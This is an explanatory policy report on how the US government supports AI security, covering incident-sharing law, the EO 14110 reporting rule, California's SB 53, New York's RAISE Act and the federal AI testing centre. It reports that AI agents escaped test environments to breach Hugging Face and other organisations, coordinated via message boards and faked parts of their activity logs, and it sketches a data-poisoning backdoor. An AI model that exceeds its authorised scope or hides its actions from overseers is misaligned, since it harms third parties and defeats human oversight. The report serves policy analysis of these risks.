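# Functions of National Governments in AI Security and What Happens When They Are Withdrawn

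## What governments contribute to AI security and how a role is withdrawn

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and attack, and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI systems or that AI systems carry out themselves. National governments contribute in four main ways. They convene rival companies, agencies and infrastructure operators to share what they know; issue standards that others accept as the reference for good practice; require companies to disclose information; and test AI systems themselves, without taking the developer's money. In the United States, several of these roles have recently shrunk, moved to another office or come close to expiring, so it matters what each role does and whether anyone else can fill it.

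The scope of AI security has changed as AI systems have changed. Early work dealt mostly with inputs that fool a narrow program such as an image classifier, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers at the policy institute RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations. The agenda now treats the protection of a model's files, the use of AI in cyberattacks and the containment of AI agents (programs that plan and take actions by themselves) as parts of one field.

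A rival can steal an AI model by copying its weights, the numbers in which training has stored what the model can do. It can also take much of a model's ability without touching its files, through a method called distillation. The rival sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that US intelligence and cyber agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the alleged distillation involved billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

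A manipulated model stays on its owner's servers but no longer behaves as its owner believes it does. One way to manipulate a model is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in its training data. In a hypothetical case, an attacker fills public code sites with programs that pair a certain comment with a flawed password check. A coding model trained on these programs may reproduce the flaw whenever a user's file contains that comment, yet pass every test that lacks it.

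AI agents have already acted without authorisation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with their usual safeguards off. It had told them to attack only within a closed test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* (2026), people familiar with the matter said a talented human would have needed a couple of weeks to do the same.

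### The four functions

Governments can convene AI companies to share what each knows about security. When Hugging Face was breached, it had the logs, but the explanation lay with OpenAI, whose agent had carried out the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on a Thursday and blamed an outside agent, and OpenAI did not say the agent was its own until the following Tuesday. According to Gekker and colleagues, knowledge is divided this way across the field. A handful of competing laboratories hold most of the security-critical knowledge, and an attack that one of them discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. Companies can meet without a government, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, already coordinates some of the leading ones, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its day-to-day sharing.

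A private host cannot grant legal protection. A company that tells its competitors about a breach has to worry about lawsuits over the breach and about antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may arrange among themselves. The US addresses these concerns through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme with liability protections for those who share signs of an attack or a defence against it. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* (2026) adds that it covers sharing between private companies as well as with the government.

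A private host also cannot share classified intelligence. Spy agencies know things about foreign hackers that no company knows, and only people with a security clearance may read them. A clearance investigation covers criminal records and past jobs, as a commercial background check does, but it also examines a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and lying in one can be a crime. The Greek outlet newmoney reported in December 2026 that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies will need closer cooperation with the federal government to get classified threat assessments.

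A standard is most useful when buyers, insurers, courts and regulators all use the same one. Without a shared standard, Gekker and colleagues argue, every bank or health system that deploys AI has to work out alone what "secure" means, and attackers can exploit the differences. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for providing one, and it also houses the government's testing centre for AI models. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency last revised in September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as its work in the field.

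Organizations outside government can also write accepted standards. Journalists, companies and officials now use RAND's scale of five security levels for AI laboratories. But a standard is harder to trust when its author has a product to sell. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds, alongside other evaluations. That may be a good idea, but perplexity scores are hard to compare between models that split text into different fragments, and competitors would have good reason to ask whether the measure favors OpenAI's models. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has no model of its own to favor. A government can also draw on better evidence, because only a fraction of attacks become public and some of its agencies see the rest.

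Only a government can legally require companies to disclose test results and incidents. Companies do this voluntarily too, and some of their reports are frank, but the company with the worst news has the least reason to publish it. When a company reports no incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether it had none or withheld them.

Independent evaluation means testing by a body that the developer neither controls nor pays. In the familiar example of car safety, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the damage, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts this with AI, where companies have largely policed themselves. One advantage of such an agency is that it does not depend on the developer's money. A private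 evaluator can have a conflict of interest even when everyone behaves well. *AI Security Priorities* is an example. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could increase demand for its services. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with knowledge of that disclosure, which is about as much as anyone can do about such a conflict.

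Unlike crash testing, some AI security testing depends on knowledge that is not widely available. To judge whether an AI laboratory's defences would hold against a foreign intelligence service, or how much a model would help one, a tester needs to know how such services operate. Government agencies have attack tools and intelligence that private teams lack.

The car comparison also fails because governments have less access to unreleased models than to cars. Anyone can buy a car and crash it without asking the maker, but an unreleased model is stored on the developer's own machines, so a government tester needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to access it.

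### Why firms undersupply security and keep incidents to themselves

Companies spend a great deal on security and would do so without any government, but they fall short against the most capable attackers. Gekker and colleagues think a laboratory can reach level 3 on RAND's scale, which stops moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year. Level 4, against highly sophisticated attackers, takes two to three years of private investment. Level 5, against states with billion-dollar budgets, takes at least five years and the active help of national security agencies. Each level costs much more than the one before, while most of the benefit, keeping the model from a rival state, goes to the country rather than to shareholders.

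The leading laboratories' current level of security is uncertain. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3. That report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it. The rating is a judgement of how well the defences would hold, not evidence that anyone has stolen a model. If it is roughly right, it fits the economic argument, because the companies have bought about as much security as the threat from criminals justifies.

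The same gap between private loss and shared benefit explains why firms keep incidents secret. In an illustrative case with invented numbers, ten firms run AI systems, and each has one incident a year that the others could learn from. A firm that writes up its incident loses 5 in staff time, embarrassment and legal exposure, while each of the other nine gains 1 from reading the report. The total gain of 9 exceeds the loss, but no firm writes a report because none of that gain goes to the firm that writes it.

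Even if the other nine firms all report, a firm is 9 ahead if it stays silent and only 4 ahead if it also reports. Since each firm does better by staying silent whatever the others do, all ten stay silent and end the year at 0. If all ten had reported, each would have ended it at 4.

If the government requires firms to report incidents, fines them *F* for hiding one, and has a chance *p* of finding out, a firm reports when *p* × *F* is more than 5. With a fine of 20 and a one-in-three chance of discovery, the expected fine is about 6.7, so every firm reports and the group's total payoff rises from 0 to 40, minus the cost of enforcement. If the chance of discovery falls to one in five, the expected fine is only 4, and firms stop reporting even though the law is still in force.

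Legal protection lowers a firm's cost of reporting. Suppose a liability shield cuts that cost from 5 to 1. The firm still loses 1 by reporting, so it does not report. Even a perfect shield that cut the cost to 0 would only make the firm indifferent. The shield can change the result if the firm also gains something by reporting. Suppose government analysts help any reporting firm trace the intruder, and this help is worth 2 to the firm. The firm would still lose 3 by reporting without the shield, but with it the firm gains 1 and therefore reports.

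Firms could also create the gain themselves by sharing reports only with other firms that report. Gekker and colleagues list such arrangements among the standard remedies for free-riding. In a club of *m* firms, each member reads *m* − 1 reports and loses 5 by filing its own, so members gain once the club has at least seven firms. With the shield, three are enough. On these numbers, a large private club could manage without any government, and the legal protection mainly lets a small one start. The drawback is that the club has to keep its reports from everybody else.

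The United States has both kinds of law. The 2015 act provides the shield, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 imposes the duty. Covered organisations must report a cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The 2022 act also lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, issue subpoenas, which raise *p* in the example.

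### How a government role goes away

Withdrawal here means any reduction of a government function, whether through repeal, a budget cut, loss of staff, expiry, a change of remit, secrecy, transfer to another office or delay. The 2022 reporting duty is an example of delay, because it does not bind anyone until CISA issues its final rule. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that CISA missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026, and that the new target is September 2026. Four and a half years after the president signed the law, companies were still preparing for it on the basis of a draft.

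Repeal and expiry are easy to see because each has a published date. Budget cuts are nearly as visible where the budget has a line for the function. A function can expire without anyone voting to end it. The 2015 sharing law had a ten-year limit that ran out on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Congress has since kept it alive with short extensions, the latest to 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business associations want it extended for ten more years. A long renewal stalled in October because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, would not accept one without a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

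The remaining forms of withdrawal are hard to see from outside. An office can keep its name, website and budget while the few people who could run a difficult test leave for better pay. A government may publish an office's new remit without saying which work has stopped. When a function is transferred, officials can truthfully say that it still exists. The US testing centre is the current example. It has lost its director, has stopped publishing and now reports informally to a White House office. The Associated Press learned of the reporting arrangement from two former officials who spoke anonymously.

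Secrecy is the hardest to judge. Some findings, such as a working method for breaking a widely used program, ought to stay secret. But if a testing body publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is testing carefully in private or hardly testing at all.

### Six tests of a substitute

When a government gives up a function, another government, an international body or a private organisation may take over all or part of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private audits of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). It contains the fullest list of what good outside scrutiny needs. That list, with some additions, gives six tests of whether a successor has really taken over a function.

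1. Access. Can the substitute see what it needs to see? For an evaluator this includes a model's internals, the training process, company records and conversations with staff. For a body that shares threat information it includes classified intelligence.
2. Expertise. Does it have people who understand both machine learning and security? They are scarce, and the laboratories want them too.
3. Authority. What happens if a company says no, or ignores the finding? A substitute with authority can compel an answer, block a sale or take away a certificate that the company needs.
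4. Independence. Who pays, who appoints the head, and can the company go shopping for a gentler examiner? Political masters count here as much as commercial ones.
5. Publication. Do outsiders learn the result in a form they can use, even if the sensitive details come out?
6. Continuity. A finding about a model can go stale within days or weeks as the developer changes it, so the work has to go on. The institution has to go on as well, through elections, budget rounds and bad years for its donors.

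Government bodies can fail these tests. An agency that depends on the developer's goodwill fails the third, and one that reports in secret to a politician will struggle to pass the fourth and fifth. A fair assessment compares a substitute with the government body as it was, and the results will often be mixed. The substitute may have more access but less authority, for example, or better staff but less secure funding.

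### The case for a smaller role and the case against

Compliance cost is the most familiar argument for a smaller government role, and it is a good one. One security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that the 2022 reporting law would cover about 316,000 organisations. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon. The draft rule would also require organisations to keep their incident records for two years. In the ten-firm example, a duty to report helps because a report worth 9 costs 5. If paperwork raised the cost to 12, every firm would have to spend 12 to produce 9, and the group would be better off if no firm reported.

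Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act, even for booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight but miss serious mistakes it made along the way. A government that writes today's tests into law may therefore lock in a bad measure, and companies would then design their agents to meet it.

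Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, is a danger in AI because a few companies employ most of the experts officials could learn from. Convening companies to discuss safety carries a similar risk, since a legal shield for those talks could also cover discussions that competitors should not have. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "dubious" on the grounds that it is a plea to operate safely.

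Findings can also become political. Critics of the testing centre's new reporting line fear that the White House could soften the centre's results to please the industry. Others reply that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, in which case the centre would be better funded but fewer people would trust its results.

In September 2026, leading developers agreed with the White House to let outside evaluators into their laboratories. Townhall argues that this voluntary accord is better than years of rulemaking by slow agencies, and the history of the 2022 reporting law is strong evidence for that view. Brundage and colleagues, who are far from hostile to government, also do not want to rely entirely on the state for technical skill, capacity and agility.

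The case against a smaller role starts with firms' incentives, which don't change when the government withdraws. In the ten-firm example, a firm that gains nothing by reporting still gains nothing after the government leaves. OpenAI describes a similar problem from within the industry. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. OpenAI has its own reasons for wanting rivals under the same rules, but a company that puts itself at a disadvantage by being cautious alone will be tempted to be less cautious next time.

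Reaching an agreement quickly is less valuable if the agreement is not binding. As the Associated Press notes, AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations. The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. The immaturity of testing is a good reason not to write a particular test into law this year, but it is not a good reason to stop funding research on tests. Better methods would help every developer and buyer, and no single firm has much reason to fund them for the rest.

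The objections apply to the four functions unevenly. Compliance cost is an objection to disclosure rules, weak science to mandatory standards and pass marks, and fear of politics to evaluation by an agency that a president controls. Apart from the antitrust concern, few of these objections apply to legal protection for sharing threat information, which the business lobby is asking the government to keep. Private auditing, the alternative with the most developed plan, would still involve the government. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and they would have the government give final approval to its standards.

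## The US reporting rule for large AI models and the state laws that followed its repeal

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government what they were training, how they guarded it and how it performed in safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine. California and New York have since passed their own disclosure laws. California's took effect in January 2026, so it already applied when AI agents entered several organisations' systems that spring and summer.

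### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president ensure that industry can supply the national defence. The act allows the government to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so Biden did not need a new vote in Congress. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objects to basing the order's testing and reporting duties on a defence statute, because worries about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs drove the order. That objection is fair for the order as a whole but weaker for section 4.2, which deals with biological weapons, software exploits and the protection of model weights.

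The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at dangerous tasks such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the released version had safeguards.

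A company cannot test a model for such abilities before training it, so the order used computing power as a proxy until Commerce wrote better criteria. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A training run at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, but real runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. If owners complied, the government would know of every cluster that could train a reportable model within weeks.

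Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, so the order would not have covered it. Estimates for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, are around 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold. These figures are rough, but a modest error would not move either model across the threshold. The order was revoked about four weeks before Grok-3's release, just as models large enough to fall under it were arriving.

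Computing power is still an imperfect proxy for a model's ability. A developer that distils a stronger model can get much of its ability with far less computation, and may stay under the reporting threshold. The total also depends on how operations are counted. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The Commerce Department later specified that this counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would halve its total.

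Covered companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were guarded. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report whatever they had found on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. A separate provision, under a law on economic emergencies, required Commerce to propose that US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

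### The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to likely developers of large AI models in January 2024. That September, it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the one-time survey quarterly.

A company planning to start a training run above 10^26 operations in August would have to email the bureau by 15 April, because each notice had to cover the following six months. The bureau would send back questions about training, weight security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped doing such work would still have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

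The proposal raised the cluster test's networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It also left biological models to a separate survey.

The bureau justified the rule on defence grounds. It said the government needed to know whether arms makers could get these models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare for adversaries using such models, for example to develop weapons. The supply argument seems weak, since American companies were actively developing AI in 2024. The arguments about tampering and hostile use are stronger, because a company's own test results are often the earliest evidence that a model could help an attacker.

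Compliance cost is a serious objection to the 2022 cyber-reporting law, but it barely applies here. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A better objection is that the duty was open-ended. The bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a company could not know in advance what the government would ask.

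The public would have learned almost nothing from the reports, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Secrecy was reasonable, since a file listing each laboratory's training plans, computing clusters and security measures would be valuable to foreign spies. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

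### The revocation

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A separate order later that month gave the reasoning on AI. That order set out an approach based on reducing regulatory burdens and promoting innovation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

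Five thousand hours a year is a small burden, but the administration's case is stronger for later years because the bureau expected the number of covered companies to grow. A threshold that covered almost no companies in 2024 would have covered every leading laboratory within a year or two unless Commerce raised it.

In practice, the revocation ended a reporting effort that had produced one completed survey and one draft rule. It left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could give the same instruction again as long as Congress keeps the act in force. But a president can cancel a predecessor's orders, so companies had little reason to set up a permanent reporting office.

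The nearest federal successor is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which invites developers to show the government certain models before release. The Congressional Research Service describes it as voluntary oversight rather than licensing.

### California's SB 53

California had tried to legislate before Trump took office. SB 1047 would have required the leading developers to undergo yearly outside audits and have a way to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

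SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, according to the office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are the part of the law most similar to the abandoned federal reports.

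The law sets no standard that a company's framework has to meet, but the company has a legal duty to keep the promises it writes there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, defends this approach on the grounds that a state may lock in bad rules if it regulates too early and may leave people exposed if it waits, so it should start by collecting evidence.

The evidence California collects depends on which incidents companies must report. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that three of them require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If no one is hurt, a company does not have to tell the state that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model. Biden's order, by contrast, treated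 weight security as something the government should know about before anything went wrong.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It doesn't require an injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. From 2027 the office will release anonymised summaries and must send them to the governor and the legislature. SB 53 bars the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

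The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties. Even if a violation were certain to be discovered, a single $1 million fine would deter a company from withholding information only if disclosure would cost it less than $1 million. A company preparing to sell shares could easily lose more than that from one unfavourable news story.

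Violations are also unlikely to be discovered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers, and outside groups watch what companies publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports this as an allegation, not a finding. It is much harder to check whether a company has left an incident out of its reports than whether it has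 published a promised document.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments adopted key definitions from California's law, including that of an incident, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

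Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The difference is smaller than it looks because, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, New York's period starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred, while California's starts at discovery. A company that investigates for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could therefore miss California's deadline but still meet New York's.

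New York's more important addition is a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will register developers, charge them fees, issue regulations and receive the incident reports. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can enforce some provisions and the state attorney general can enforce others. Compulsory fees make the office's income less exposed to state budget cuts, and developers cannot choose a more lenient regulator. The office will still have to hire people who understand the models. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

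### Federal attempts to override the states

The administration that ended federal reporting has also tried to stop the states from replacing it. IAPP reports that a December 2025 executive order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a unified national approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, attributes this opposition to a concern that overregulation would discourage AI development.

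An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only Congress, or a court that finds the statute in conflict with federal law or the Constitution, can displace it. As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive AI law, according to Mission Local. In November, Ziosi was still advising California on how to carry out SB 53.

The best argument for a single national rule is that fifty different ones would be expensive to follow and that states lack the expertise to judge national security risks. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, says that regulation works better at the federal level. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger state laws, agree that the federal government will often have to lead on national security threats.

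But the states have so far copied one another. Illinois's SB 315 defines an incident the same way as the laws in California and New York. California and New York also let their regulators accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own, though California requires the federal rule to be at least substantially equivalent. The federal government could therefore write a rule of comparable strength and take over incident reporting without overriding any state. If Congress barred state laws without creating a federal rule, no one would have to report incidents. If it adopted SB 53's terms as a national ceiling, states could not close any gaps they found in them.

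### Disclosure of the 2026 agent incidents

Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent, a figure KQED repeats. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

More details emerged in August, when OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through message boards, as Fortune (2026) reports. Late that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation they had carried out with access granted by OpenAI. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

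Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests dated back to April. Meta has also publicised intrusions by its systems. In September, Reuters revealed a further OpenAI case, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* do not give the dates when the developers discovered these other intrusions or warned the victims. The table marks missing dates with a dash.

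| Incident | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July | Irregular activity in May; own agents identified on 20 July | Hugging Face found the breach itself | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | — | — | Reuters, September |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations, in tests dating back to April | — | — | Anthropic, 30 July |
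| Meta systems enter outside organisations | — | — | Meta, after 21 July |

SB 53 seems to have required none of these disclosures. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local writes that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta and German cases either. New York's act had not taken effect, and the federal duty to report cyber incidents still lacked a final rule.

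Snow's answer on Hugging Face is open to question. Nobody was hurt, so the breach could count only as deception of the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the testing condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and had not designed the test to provoke deception. They could not tell whether the agents had hidden what they did. METR has since reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue, but it published this more than two weeks after the hearing.

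The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is harder to meet, since a breach with limited costs and no injuries is far less serious than 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that SB 53 requires a company to provide details only if an incident shows an increased risk, but officials usually need those details to judge whether it does.

It is unknown whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway. Snow's statement does not make this clear, and the reports are confidential. Next year's summaries may not show it either, because the office will anonymise them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Even if the incident was reportable, the law would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, because it requires companies to report to the state.

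The abandoned federal rule would have been no better at alerting officials to incidents. It set no deadline for reporting them, and the bureau would have learned of a break-in only if the break-in was relevant to one of the bureau's questions. But the rule would have given officials earlier warning of the danger. It required a company planning a training run above the threshold to give notice, and then to hand over red-team results on finding and exploiting software flaws. Federal officials would probably have known that OpenAI had an unreleased model with strong hacking skills before its agents reached Hugging Face. California's quarterly summaries might contain similar information, but only if the developer has assessed the risk and chosen to describe it in detail.

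Wiener says that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so, and his claim cannot be tested because the bill was vetoed. It is more certain that the bill's mandatory audits would have given outsiders access to the laboratories on terms the companies did not set, which METR and Redwood did not have.

The emergency office replies that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since minor reports could overwhelm a small agency. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, similarly praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. AI agents have now demonstrated the risk, so by that standard the case for widening the law is stronger than it was.

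OpenAI now wants a broader law, though it once opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In the wording Engadget quotes, OpenAI proposes that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, and that they strengthen their own defences. Both would be useful, but a company can monitor its models closely without telling anyone what it finds. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt, with relaxed deadlines for all but the worst cases. They would also let officials demand more details and pass them to federal agencies, which some of the state laws now restrict.

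## The US government's testing centre for AI models

Biden's reporting rule would have required developers to tell officials what they found when they tested their own models. His administration also founded an office that could test models itself, the US AI Safety Institute, in late 2023 within NIST, the government's standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre has never had the power to require developers to provide a model. In 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, though it continued testing.

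### How a test works

The centre tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers, which no law requires them to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. In May 2026 the centre announced that it would also evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The developer then gives the testers early access, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. They protect the public, but a tester who sees a model refuse to write an attack program cannot tell whether it is able to write one. This matters because an attacker may avoid the refusal by stealing the weights or finding a wording that gets past the filters.

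Much of the expertise comes from outside the centre. In November 2024 the centre set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among the founding members the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, along with the cyber defence agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

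A small office in the Commerce Department could not employ all these specialists, and some of them could not do the work in the open. Judging whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerously accurate requires people who know the correct answer, and they are not free to explain it to a private tester. The taskforce can run such tests in classified settings. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the company signed up partly because companies cannot carry out national security evaluations alone.

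Results depend heavily on how the testers set up the task. A model that finds a working attack in one try out of ten scores 10 per cent if it gets a single try per task. With ten independent tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The lower figure is more relevant when a failed first attempt will trip an alarm, and the higher one when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, had this kind of choice in mind when he told the centre to publish what it tests for, writing that an assessment of a model's abilities is only as good as the threat model behind it.

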